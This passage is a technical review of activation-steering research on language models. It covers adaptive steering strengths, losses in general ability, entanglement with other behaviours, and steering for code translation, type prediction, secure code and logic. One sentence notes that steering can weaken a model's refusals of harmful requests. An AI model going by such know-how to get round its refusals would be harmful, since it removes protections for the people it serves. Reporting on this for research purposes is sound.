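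For most tasks, Hsu and colleagues extracted the concept vectors from 200 labelled prompts, usually with an RFM. They trained the sensing vectors on ten further prompts that don't mention the desired behaviour, each paired with an example of the desired output. The sensing vectors start at zero, and training adjusts them to make the example outputs more probable while the model's weights and the concept vectors stay fixed. Each update needs only one forward and one backward pass, with no text to generate or grade, so tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 195 seconds per task instead of 3,910.

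Hsu and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks, from step-by-step arithmetic to C++ coding, with 50 test prompts each. They also replaced the concept vectors with random directions.

| Model | Fixed, RFM vector | CLAS, RFM vector | Fixed, random direction | CLAS, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 86.5% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 88.0% | 35.6% | 65.6% |
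| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 83.6% | 24.7% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 22.9% | 46.5% |

*Average scores across the 11 tasks, from Hsu and colleagues.*

CLAS beat the fixed coefficient by 8 to 21 points, but the gain varied by task. It was 34 points for step-by-step arithmetic and 1.5 for positive sentiment, while scores fell by 5 points on a task that called for pompous vocabulary. A fixed coefficient seems to be enough for tone, but not for tasks that take several different steps.

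It is less clear how much of the gain comes from adapting to the input. CLAS also sets a separate strength for every layer and learns from the example outputs word by word, whereas the grid search uses them only to pick one fixed coefficient. Another adaptive method in the same comparison uses a probe to decide when to steer but scales every layer by one shared number, and it did about as well as the fixed coefficient. On Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with learned strengths outperformed the RFM vector with a fixed one, so much of the gain must have come from the sensing vectors themselves.

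CLAS can steer different parts of the same output in opposite directions, which a constant steering strength cannot do. Hsu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B fill in a structured record with one field that copied a text and two that restated it. Using one concept vector per layer, CLAS made one restatement more positive and the other more negative, and left the copied text and the format intact.

### Loss of general ability

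Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how steering affects a model's performance on an unrelated exam. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Given a plain description of a behaviour, it generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish the two sets, and works out new values for those features. They steered models towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, while the models answered 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

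Under Auto Steer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 46% of the questions correctly, against 66% when the prompt asked for the behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B scored 73% against 87%. With neither steering nor a request for the behaviour, the two models scored 64.1% and 85.5%, so steering lowered their accuracy by about 18 and 12 points. A judge model also rated the reasoning as less coherent, with its average score on a five-point scale falling from 4.57 to 2.24 for the smaller model and from 4.95 to 3.89 for the larger.

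The damage varied widely with the behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 61% when steered to be concise, but only 32% when steered to be funny and 25% when steered to be educational. Guessing would also score 25% on four-option questions. Some of the drop reflects formatting rather than lost access to facts, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required tag, and incoherent answers often lacked it.

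None of the 14 behaviours was "answer exam questions correctly", so the experiment measures how much changing a model's manner harms its performance on another task. It provides little evidence about whether a C++ vector would harm a model that is writing C++. It also tested feature values that Auto Steer chose, not RFM vectors with a coefficient tuned for the task.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models with up to 500 concepts, and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and several other abilities. For methods with an adjustable strength, the side effects generally increased along with the intended effect. Any activation method that brought out the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also did more damage. They did not test RFM. They did test the difference in means and PCA, and directions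 of this kind generally caused more damage for a given effect than those trained directly on example outputs.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, these gains vanished or turned into losses. If any small disturbance had been enough to help, the reversed direction should have helped too. The concept vectors therefore probably overlapped with something useful for the other tests.

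The amount of damage also depends on the method, and it can occur even when steering fails. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding and colleagues averaged results across eight target behaviours. Steering with PCA vectors lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score by 20 points on a reading-comprehension test and 14 on MMLU, while difference-in-means vectors changed its score by no more than 1 point on any of four general tests. The larger Llama-2-13B-Chat lost at most about 4 points with PCA. The PCA vectors also did little to produce the target behaviours in the 7B model. On the hallucination questions, it chose the target answer 58% of the time without steering and 28% with PCA steering.

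Broad tests can miss this kind of damage, because a model may still chat normally after losing a more specialised ability. Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task at a time and tested them on all 11. The models' ability to follow everyday instructions declined very little, but their performance on narrower, more specialised tasks sometimes got much worse.

### Entanglement with other behaviours

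The more two concepts' directions overlap, the more steering one changes the other. Suppose the two concept vectors, c and d, have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3. Adding εc to an activation then raises its score along d by 0.3ε. With ε = 0.6 and the same c and d at all 32 layers, steering at every layer would raise the score along d by a total of 0.3 × 0.6 × 32 = 5.76.

Siu and colleagues tested whether steering one behaviour also changes others, which they call entanglement, in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used five methods to steer for bias, harmful content or hallucination, then measured ten behaviours they had not steered, including flattery, moral judgement, political views and scientific reasoning. Their score for the intended effect is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If 60% of answers are free of hallucinations before steering and 80% after, the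 score is (80 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.5. They measure entanglement by how much the other behaviours change.

Steering lowered scores for social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery and not claiming human traits, by as much as 76%, and scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%. It also shifted political views in either direction. No method was best throughout. How well steering worked, and how much else it changed, depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

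### Fixed settings under stress

Someone who deploys a steered model can't retune the steering strength for every new kind of prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* reproduces this constraint by fixing one strength for each method and model, then changing the prompts. Some changes assign the model a role or replace the options A and B with 1 and 2. Others translate the question into Chinese or encode it in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols.

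A method must meet three criteria. First, it must have a clear and consistent effect on ordinary prompts, including an average probability of at least 70% for the target answer and a rise of at least 15 points over the unsteered model. Second, it must not lower general ability by more than 2 points. Third, the steered model must keep at least 80% of its target-answer probability under the worst stress test.

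On questions about refusal, Ding and colleagues tested two methods against all three gates on four models. All eight combinations failed the first gate, four passed the second and one passed the third. The thresholds are strict, so a combination can fail the first gate even when steering has an effect. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, the difference in means raised the probability of the target answer from 65% to 77%, a rise of 12 points when the gate requires 15.

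Base64 encoding did the most consistent harm. On the hallucination questions, it cut the target-answer probability for the same model and method from 78% to 49%, about chance for two options. Rewording the options cut it only to 72%. But a small model may be unable to read Base64, so some of what looks like fragile steering could be a failure to understand the question. The third gate compares the steered model under stress with the steered model on ordinary prompts, and doesn't account for how the same change affects the unsteered model.

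Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the steered and unsteered models in the same language. They took concept vectors and steering strengths from English and applied them to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with the difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 on a two-point scale, both in English and in the other languages. But the loss in fluency rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages, and the loss in relevance to the question rose from 0.27 to 0.61, which a user who checked only for the concept would miss.

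## Code translation by steering

A steered translation can fail in two ways. The model may not switch to the target language, or it may switch but write a program that no longer does what the original did. The share of attempts that succeed is the product of two rates:

P(correct translation) = P(target language) × P(program works, given the target language)

Suppose a model given a vague prompt answers in C++ 60% of the time, and 80% of those programs work, so 48% of all attempts produce working C++. With steering, the model answers in C++ 95% of the time, but only 70% of the C++ programs work. The success rate rises to 66.5%, even though the model has become worse at writing C++. Asking for C++ in the prompt might have raised the share of C++ answers just as much without making the programs less likely to work. A higher overall score can therefore come entirely from the choice of language,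 and most experiments on steering code measure that choice better than they measure whether the program works.

### From Python to JavaScript

In the 2025 version of their paper, Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to translate Python into JavaScript. They used about 300 examples in total for training and testing, all from the coding-interview site LeetCode. Each test prompt contained a Python program, a request for "a single, different re-writing of this program with the same function", and a note that an expert in all programming languages would judge the output, but no mention of JavaScript.

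One of their published examples is the exercise Two Sum, which asks for the positions of two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The Python program goes through the list once and stores each number's position in a dictionary. At each number, it computes the complement, which is the target minus that number, and checks whether the dictionary already contains it. For the list 2, 7, 11, 15 and the target 9, it first stores position 0 for the number 2. At 7, it computes 9 − 7 = 2, finds 2 in the dictionary and returns positions 0 and 1.

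When steered with the JavaScript vectors, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a function with the same single loop and the same complement as the Python original, but it replaced the dictionary with a JavaScript Map and `enumerate` with an ordinary counter. These are the usual JavaScript counterparts, so the model did more than swap keywords. In another example, which finds the longest stretch of text without a repeated character, the translation also kept the original's two moving markers and its set of characters already seen. Adding Python vectors to a prompt with a JavaScript program produced translations in the opposite direction.

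To score the outputs, Beaglehole and colleagues first used a script to count strings typical of each language, such as "def" and "elif" for Python and "function" and "===" for JavaScript. They treated an attempt as a failure unless most of these strings were JavaScript. They then had GPT-4o compare each remaining program with the original and rate the translation from 1 to 5, telling it not to deduct points for changed names.

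A method could therefore get a low average rating either because the model stayed in Python or because it wrote poor JavaScript. The language check could also mistake Java for JavaScript, since several of the strings it looked for, including "if (", "while (" and "null", are just as common in Java. The instructions to GPT-4o didn't name the target language, so a correct Java program could have passed the check and received a 5. This probably happened rarely, since the vectors came from JavaScript examples, but trying to run each program as JavaScript would have ruled it out.

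RFM was the best of the five extraction methods overall. Linear and logistic regression also did better than the difference in means and PCA, and the PCA vectors produced no valid code translations. For human languages, however, all five methods translated English sentences into Mandarin, German and Spanish, with similar average ratings.

Beaglehole and colleagues don't explain why PCA failed only on code. One possibility is that Python and JavaScript are harder to tell apart than two human languages. Both use English keywords, and two versions of a program often share variable names, numbers and structure. If the language accounts for only a small part of the difference between two half-finished programs, PCA may pick up a larger difference unrelated to language.

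None of the vectors was tested on a prompt that explicitly asked for JavaScript, so the ranking shows only which one works best when the prompt doesn't name a language.

### How far the ratings show that programs work

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the team randomly picked 15 programs from those rated 5 out of 5 and tested them by hand. Fourteen ran and passed at least five test cases. The remaining program did the same after the team removed an extra curly brace.

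This is good evidence that the top rating usually meant a working program, but the sample is small. If 14 of 15 programs pass, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate among all top-rated programs runs from about 68% to almost 100%. The check also covered only top-rated programs, so estimating how many attempts gave a working translation would require the share of programs with each rating and a similar test of those rated 4 or lower.

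Five test cases can also miss typical translation errors. Python sorts the numbers 10, 9 and 1 into 1, 9, 10, but JavaScript's built-in `sort` gives 1, 10, 9 because it compares them as text by default. A program that relies on this default passes every test with single-digit numbers but can fail on longer ones. GPT-4o might or might not detect such a mistake when reading the code, and a person who writes five quick tests might also miss it.

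The model may also have recalled the standard JavaScript solution instead of translating the Python program, since Two Sum is among the best-known exercises on LeetCode and solutions in many languages are widely available online. The example fits either explanation, because the Python program was already the standard solution. Testing a program with an unusual method or a deliberate quirk would distinguish them, since only a translation should preserve those features. The test prompt also made the explanations harder to tell apart. It asked for a "different" program with the same function, so a change of algorithm wouldn't have counted as an error.

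### The C++ claim

The claim of better translation that accompanied the *Science* paper concerns C++ rather than JavaScript. UC San Diego's announcement doesn't give the size of the improvement, the number of programs or the models used for this test. It also doesn't say whether anyone ran the code or what the steered model was compared with. In the abstract of a later version of the preprint, Beaglehole and colleagues write that steering "can improve model capabilities beyond standard prompting", which suggests that they compared it with some kind of prompt.

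If that prompt was only a request for another version of the program, as in the JavaScript test, the steered model could have scored higher just by writing C++. If it specified C++, a higher score would mean that steering improved the program or at least made the model follow the request more reliably.

The JavaScript ratings can't substitute for the missing C++ figures, because translating Python into C++ also requires working out types. Python and JavaScript both let a programmer write a function without declaring each variable's type. In C++ the types must be fixed before the program runs, so a translator has to infer them from Python code that may never state them, and one wrong declaration can stop the whole program from compiling.

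A wrong type can also go unnoticed. Python integers can be as large as memory allows, but a C++ `int` usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a Python program multiplies 100,000 by 100,000, it gets 10 billion, which is too large for an `int`. A C++ translation that uses `int` compiles and gives the right answer for small inputs but fails for large ones. A vector that reliably switches the model to C++ won't necessarily help it choose a larger type.

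The researchers also report, in a passage that UC San Diego quotes, that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". This means steering changes their output more successfully, but it doesn't necessarily improve their code more. The improvement could even be smaller, because steering has less to add when a model already translates code well when prompted.

### Solving exercises in C++

Hsu and colleagues included steering towards "C++ coding solutions" among their 11 tests of input-dependent steering. Each of the 50 test prompts contained a LeetCode problem, with no Python program to translate and no mention of the language to use. The desired answer was a solution in C++.

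Steering with RFM vectors and a fixed coefficient scored 57.0% on average across the four models. Letting the coefficient depend on the input raised the average to 62.5%.

That is a small gain for the number of tests. Each method was tested on 50 problems with each of four models, giving 200 answers, so if every answer was scored right or wrong, 5.5 points correspond to 11 answers. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.9 points, nearly as large as the difference. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise because both methods were tested on the same problems, but varying the coefficient may still have little or no benefit on this task.

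These scores also don't distinguish answers in the wrong language from faulty translations. Across the 11 tasks, Hsu and colleagues graded answers with GPT-5 mini or by exact match with a reference answer, neither of which involves running a program. A score of 57% could mean the models often stayed in Python, wrote faulty C++, or did some of each.

On the C++ task, as on some other tasks, random directions with learned strengths were competitive with RFM vectors. The strengths were learned from ten LeetCode problems with C++ solutions, and those examples seem to have supplied much of what the model needed. The fixed-coefficient results are therefore better evidence about the concept vector itself, because in those tests the vector alone determines which way the activations move.

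### Changing the default language or library

Choosing a programming language is simpler than translating a program, and it is a cleaner test of whether language choice has its own direction in a model's activations. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) noted that models asked for code without further instructions tend to default to the same few languages and libraries. They tried to shift these defaults in CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

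One of the five pairs Rahman and colleagues used was Python and C++. The others were pairs of libraries, which are collections of ready-made code: PyTorch and TensorFlow for machine learning, STL and Boost for C++, Matplotlib and Seaborn for charts, and NumPy and CuPy for numerical calculations. For each library pair, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts asking for one library, 100 asking for the other and 100 that mentioned neither. The Python and C++ prompts came from MultiPL-E, a collection of programming exercises. Rahman and colleagues made neutral versions of its 162 prompts by removing the function signature and anything else that revealed the language, leaving only the description of the problem.

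They used the difference in means, averaging the activations of the last few tokens of each prompt. They steered a single layer rather than every layer, trying each one on half of the prompts, keeping the one that produced the target most often, and testing it on the other half. That left 81 exercises for the final test of Python against C++.

Without steering, all three models strongly favoured Python and NumPy and rarely produced C++, Boost or CuPy. Steering shifted all of them towards the chosen target. The effect was strongest in CodeGemma-7B, where steering often determined the language or library almost completely. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also responded strongly, but more readily to common targets than to rare ones. Llama-3.1-8B responded more weakly and less consistently. Rahman and colleagues suggest that its representations of these choices may be more entangled. It is also the only general-purpose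 model of the three, and the vector acted at just one layer, so Llama might have needed steering at several.

In a harder test, the prompt contained an explicit instruction to use one language or library while the vector steered towards the other. The output often matched the vector instead of the instruction. Steering worked best towards common choices such as Python, STL, NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and less consistently towards Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. This test doesn't show that steering towards C++ works better than asking for it, because a user who wants C++ would not normally ask for Python.

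Rahman and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-32B, to identify which language or library each output used, but didn't test whether the programs were correct. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully measure correctness or quality. When they raised the steering coefficient from 1 to 4.5 for Matplotlib and Seaborn in CodeGemma-7B, the model chose the target library more often. Beyond a moderate strength, however, its code became increasingly repetitive or incomplete, and an incomplete program could still count as a success if it used the target library.

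The difference in means worked well for Rahman and colleagues but less well in the JavaScript experiment. The two experiments differ in so many ways that the cause is hard to isolate. Rahman and colleagues averaged over several tokens, searched for the best layer, and learned the direction from requests for code rather than from half-finished translations. Their test was also easier in one respect, because they described problems in English, which leaves the model free to answer in any language. A prompt that contains a whole Python program makes the model more likely to continue in Python.

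| Experiment | Task for the steered model | Test of the language | Test of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025 version | Restate a Python program, in JavaScript | Count of typical strings | GPT-4o rating; 15 top-rated programs tested by hand |
| Hsu and colleagues | Solve a problem in C++ | Not scored separately | Graded without running the code |
| Rahman and colleagues | Write code in the target language or with the target library | Qwen3-32B | None |

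*What each experiment measured.*

### Why the language can change while the algorithm stays

One vector per layer can be enough to translate a program because the vector only has to shift the model towards writing JavaScript. The model can already express a loop or a dictionary in that language. The vector is the same for every program, so it can't contain the details of any of them, but the model can get those details from the original program, which stays in the prompt and is available to the attention steps at every token.

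The first few tokens probably matter most. Once the model has written `function twoSum(nums, target) {`, it is far more likely to continue in JavaScript than in any other language, with or without steering. A vector that changes which language the model starts in can therefore have a large effect on the rest of the answer. This would help explain why the choice of language is one of the easier things to steer. It would also mean that a successful switch is little evidence that the vector helps with the difficult parts later in the program.

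For the rest of the program to survive the switch, the activations must keep what a program does at least partly separate from the language it is in. In the simplest case, an activation is a sum of the two:

h(program, language) = a(program) + b(language)

Suppose a program's activation has two coordinates. The first depends only on the algorithm, and the second depends only on the language, with a value of 0 for Python and 2 for JavaScript. As with the English and Chinese sentences earlier, the same shift then converts every example, and here that shift is (0, 2). Adding it to the activation of a new Python program at (5, 0) gives (5, 2), the activation for the same algorithm in JavaScript.

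Real programs won't fit this pattern exactly, because some algorithms look different in different languages. If the natural JavaScript version of the new program were at (4, 2) instead, the steered activation would miss it by one unit. The model might then write JavaScript that imitates Python idioms or is subtly wrong. The errors would probably be largest where the languages differ most, as with integer sizes in C++.

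*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) provides some evidence for such a separation. It tests whether steering can carry a strategy, such as recursion, from a program in one language to a program in another, rather than change the language and keep the algorithm. A recursive function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of it. The experiment takes an internal state from the model's processing of a "donor" program and uses it to steer the model as it writes a "recipient" program.

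In one example, the donor is a recursive Rust program that sums the digits of a number, and the recipient is a Haskell program that sums the squares of the digits. After steering with the Rust state, the model writes a Haskell program that still sums the squares but takes its recursive approach from the Rust program. For the number 34, the new program adds 4² to a running total of 0, then adds 3² and returns 25.

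Steering produced a different program from the one the model wrote when asked for recursion in words, though both give 25. When asked, the model wrote a shorter Haskell program that has no running total and computes 4² plus the answer for 3. That program handles zero on a separate line, as Haskell programmers often do. The steered program begins with an `if`, as the Rust donor does, and passes the running total to a helper function. Across the language pairs, steering sometimes produced forms that the model would not normally use in the recipient language.

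With a single donor, how often the transfer worked depended heavily on both languages, and some combinations failed. So strategy and language are separable in some cases but not in general. The experiment also transferred a strategy rather than a language, so it supports only indirectly the idea that a C++ or JavaScript vector leaves the algorithm unchanged. A more direct test would steer many programs with unusual algorithms into another language, run the translations, and check whether each still used the original method.

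## Steering on other narrow tasks, compared with prompting

A steered translation can score higher only because the model switches to the right language. Other experiments use tasks where the prompt already makes the goal clear, such as naming a variable's type or judging whether an argument is valid. A higher score on those tasks is better evidence that steering makes a model more accurate.

### Repairing broken type predictions

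Python and TypeScript let programmers state the type of a variable but don't require it. If a function takes an argument `s`, converts it to lower case and reverses it, the right annotation for `s` is `str`, meaning text. Language models are good at filling in such annotations. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, found that they could make a correct prediction wrong with edits that don't change what the program does. They renamed variables and types and deleted other annotations at random until the model failed. In one 70-line program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the model's answer from the correct `dict` to `Repository`.

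For each of five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers collected hundreds of pairs of programs, an original that the model got right and an edited version that it got wrong. The steering vector for a layer is the difference between the model's mean activations on the originals and on the edited versions, taken just before the model writes the type. They then tested each model on 100 other edited programs that it had got wrong, so accuracy without steering was zero. In TypeScript, steering five neighbouring layers corrected 50–60% of these failures when the programs contained every kind of edit, and up to 80% when only type names had changed. Steering worked best in the later middle layers.

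No type was the right answer to more than four of the 100 questions, so the vector can't have achieved this by pushing every answer towards one common type. Random vectors did much worse, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the result either. Vectors computed from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python, and vice versa, which suggests that they capture something about types in general rather than the syntax of one language.

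Lucchetti and Guha also tried putting two solved examples of edited programs in the prompt. This almost always corrected fewer predictions than steering did. But they compared the best steering result for each model, language and kind of edit with a single prompting strategy, which gave steering more chances to do well. They didn't, for example, ask the models to ignore the names and work out the type from how the program uses the variable.

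Steering didn't make the predicted types more precise. Sometimes the model's wrong answer was a vague but permissible type, such as `any`, which accepts every value. The more of a model's errors were permissible, the less steering helped (a correlation of −0.69). The tests contained only cases the model had gotten wrong, so they don't measure how many correct predictions the same vector would have broken.

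### Correct code and confident code

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, listed at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, describes a direction for the correctness of a whole program. The experiments tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MBPP+, a collection of short Python exercises with tests. Adding the direction raised pass@1, the share of exercises solved in one attempt, by as much as 15.6% in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

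The rises are more informative than the falls, since almost any strong disturbance can break a working program. It is unclear from the abstract whether the rises are in percentage points or relative to the original score. A model that solved 60% of the exercises would reach about 76% if the 15.6% rise is in percentage points, and about 69% if it is relative. The phrase "as much as" suggests that these rises are the best of several settings.

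Steering worked less well in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where steering with a sparse autoencoder feature corrected 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. If the model initially solved 50 of 100 exercises, steering would fix about two programs and break about seven. At those rates, steering every program increases the number of correct programs only if the model initially fails on more than 78% of the exercises. Some of the corrections were genuine bug fixes, so the feature did help, but only on a few programs. A single success rate would hide how many problems steering made worse, so *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) counts improved and worsened problems separately.

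A direction can also separate good code from bad even if steering along it doesn't improve the code. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents whether the model is on the right track. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 as feedback. For the first rewrite after the assistant had discovered the criterion, they subtracted the activations before the words that met it from the activations after those words. They averaged these differences across conversations to get the value axis.

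Correct LeetCode solutions scored higher on this axis than corrupted versions. But one corruption only shortened every variable name to a single letter, which doesn't necessarily break a program. The axis separated those versions from the originals more clearly than it separated buggy versions, so it seems to respond partly to how code looks.

Jiang and colleagues then steered the model on 225 LeetCode problems, generating ten solutions per problem at each steering strength. Steering towards high value gave shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints, while steering towards low value gave longer programs with rambling comments. They measured these features of style, but not whether the programs passed tests.

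One published example suggests that steering can change a program's style without changing whether it is correct. The task is to decide whether one string of digits can become another by repeatedly sorting parts of it. Sorting the whole of "21" gives "12", so the correct answer for that pair is yes. The unsteered program and the programs steered towards high and low value all return no. The high-value program is the same as the unsteered one except that it has no type hints, and it contains the same mistake.

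A single example can't establish the overall pass rate. However, on questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, steering towards high value made the model more likely to predict that its unfinished solution would be correct and less likely to reconsider it. This is harmful when the solution is wrong.

### Steering towards secure code

Code that passes its tests can still be unsafe. A common flaw is pasting a user's input directly into a database command, which lets an attacker add their own instructions. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) steered six models away from such flaws. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote this kind of command when steered toward insecure code and used safe placeholders for the input when steered toward secure code.

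To find the steering vector, they showed a model a secure and an insecure version of the same program as options A and B, in random order, and recorded its activation at each option's letter. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the secure and insecure options. Fifty pairs of Python programs were enough. They added the vector at one layer with a coefficient of 1, choosing the layer by how often steering changed the model's choice between A and B. They didn't choose the layer by benchmark score, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gains.

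The main benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 programming prompts. Tests check whether each program works, and two analysis tools check it for known security flaws.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered in reverse | Change in share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.8% | 60.3% | 47.3% | +4.1 points |
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.1% | 48.2% | 42.9% | −2.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2% | 48.7% | 37.1% | +3.3 points |
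| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% | +2.9 points |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.0% | 34.9% | 31.6% | +0.2 points |
| StarCoder2-7B | 45.5% | 46.4% | 42.2% | −0.1 points |

*Share of programs that both work and are secure, from Wendlinger and colleagues. The last column compares steered with unsteered models and ignores security.*

The gains range from 1 to 7.5 points, and the smallest is within the margin of error. Compared with no steering, reversing the direction lowered the score in four models but raised it slightly in CodeLlama and Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence that the direction specifically represents security is weaker in those two.

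Wendlinger and colleagues prompted the models by placing a code comment that stressed security before the program. Steering easily beats this prompt, but the models scored lower with the prompt than without it. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 49.7% to 46.2%, and StarCoder2's fell from 45.5% to 13.7%, because the models often just wrote more comments.

The comment looks better when the model gets ten attempts at each task. On CWEval, a second benchmark with tasks in five programming languages, CodeLlama produced at least one secure, working program for 51% of tasks with the comment, 42% with steering and 39% with neither. So even a clumsy prompt could lead to secure, working programs, though not reliably on the first attempt.

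One of the stronger alternatives to steering, constrained decoding, forces the output to follow hand-written rules about safe and unsafe keywords. It beat steering on CodeGuard+, scoring 59.2% with Llama-3.1-8B and 62.4% with DeepSeek, and combining the two methods raised the scores further. On CWEval, steering was ahead by about one point.

Fine-tuned CodeLlama scored 25.5%, much worse than steered CodeLlama. Mistral did about equally well with fine-tuning (49.0%) and steering (48.7%), going by the steering figure in Wendlinger and colleagues' main results. Their comparison with fine-tuning lists steered Mistral at 42.2%, but this is probably a copying error, because the steered Mistral figures there are almost identical to the unsteered CodeLlama figures elsewhere in the paper.

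### Validity and plausibility in arguments

The largest gains are on logic tasks. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. An example of an invalid syllogism is "All celestial bodies are stars. Some planets are celestial bodies. Therefore, no planets are stars." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which imply that some planets are stars. Language models, like people, often accept invalid arguments like this because the conclusion sounds right.

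Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, tried to correct this bias. First, they trained a linear probe on English examples to classify a syllogism as valid or invalid from the model's activations. They also averaged the activations of valid and of invalid syllogisms that the model had judged correctly. For a new syllogism, the software takes the probe's verdict and moves the activation h part of the way towards the average C for that verdict:

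h → h + α(C − h)

For example, if h = (2, 6), C = (4, 2) and α = 0.5, the new activation is (3, 4). The shift depends on the original activation, unlike the shift from adding a fixed concept vector.

| Model | English: unsteered | English: steered | English: probe alone | Nine other languages: unsteered | Nine other languages: steered | Nine other languages: probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
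| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 65.3% | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7% | 89.6% | 97.4% | 67.4% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 60.1% | 71.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 87.4% | 91.7% | 57.6% | 77.0% | 82.7% |

*Accuracy at judging validity, from Maraia and colleagues.*

Steering raised accuracy by 17 to 29 points in English. The side effects were small. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose by about 2% on Wikipedia text. Rewording the syllogisms cut Qwen's steered accuracy from 97.3% to 88.7%, but its unsteered accuracy fell just as much.

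Most of this result comes from the probe. All four steered models answered an English syllogism correctly whenever the probe classified it correctly. Steering mainly made the models repeat the probe's classification, and outputting that classification directly would have been at least as accurate. The result does show that the activations contain information about validity that the models don't fully use in their answers. But this may overstate the models' grasp of logic, because the whole dataset comes from 24 argument patterns. If the same patterns appear in the training and test sets, a probe can learn which patterns are valid without checking whether each conclusion follows.

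Maraia and colleagues compared the steered models with unsteered ones, not with models prompted to ignore whether the conclusion is true.

### Does steering activate an ability the model already has?

Lucchetti and Guha attribute their result to a general mechanism in the models for working out types, which misleading names keep from activating and the vector switches back on. Maraia and colleagues likewise call their methods "amplifiers of a latent reasoning ability". On this view, a concept vector is too simple to teach a model anything new, but it can trigger an ability that the prompt did not.

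If this explanation is right, steering should help when the model has the ability but isn't using it, and not when it lacks the knowledge. To test this, researchers need to establish before steering whether the model has the ability. Otherwise, they could attribute any success to a latent ability and any failure to a missing one, and no result could count against the explanation.

Type prediction meets this requirement for the first half of the prediction, because every model had already solved the original version of each program. However, most of the models had seen the original files during training, so they may have remembered some of the types rather than worked them out. Still, the transfer between Python and TypeScript is easier to explain with a general mechanism than with memory of particular files.

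The experiment doesn't test the second half, because Lucchetti and Guha left out every prediction that a model got wrong before any edit. A simple extension would be to steer the models on those cases too. If steering corrected as many of them as it did of the edited programs, the vector must do more than restore a disrupted ability.

The syllogism results provide some evidence that steering doesn't help when a model lacks the ability a task needs. Maraia and colleagues also trained networks to convert the activation for a concrete sentence, such as "all flowers are plants", into the activation for its abstract form, "all X are Y". Steering towards the abstract form raised Qwen's accuracy to about 97%, but one of the two networks lowered Llama's from 58.9% to 51.2%. Llama also did poorly on abstract syllogisms without steering. If it can't handle the abstract form, moving its activations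 towards that form shouldn't help. But the networks may simply have failed to learn the conversion for Llama.

Repeated sampling offers another independent measure. If a model writes a secure, working program in one of ten attempts, it has the ability in some sense but doesn't use it reliably. On CWEval, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 13.6% of single attempts, but it solved 30.6% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, a gap of 17 points. Steering raised the single-attempt success rate to 16.8%, closing about a fifth of that gap. It closed 16% of the gap for DeepSeek, 10% for Mistral and 5% for CodeLlama. The ability to write secure code is therefore often present, but one fixed vector activates only a little of it.

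So steering can fail even when the model has the ability. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes medical errors that a probe could detect but a fixed vector couldn't correct, although the same software did change whether the model refused requests. The paper attributes this difference to refusal being a yes-or-no decision that the model makes at its first token. The choice of programming language also depends heavily on the first few tokens. A fixed vector is better suited to such decisions than to a calculation in which several steps must all be right.

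### Steering against a well-written prompt

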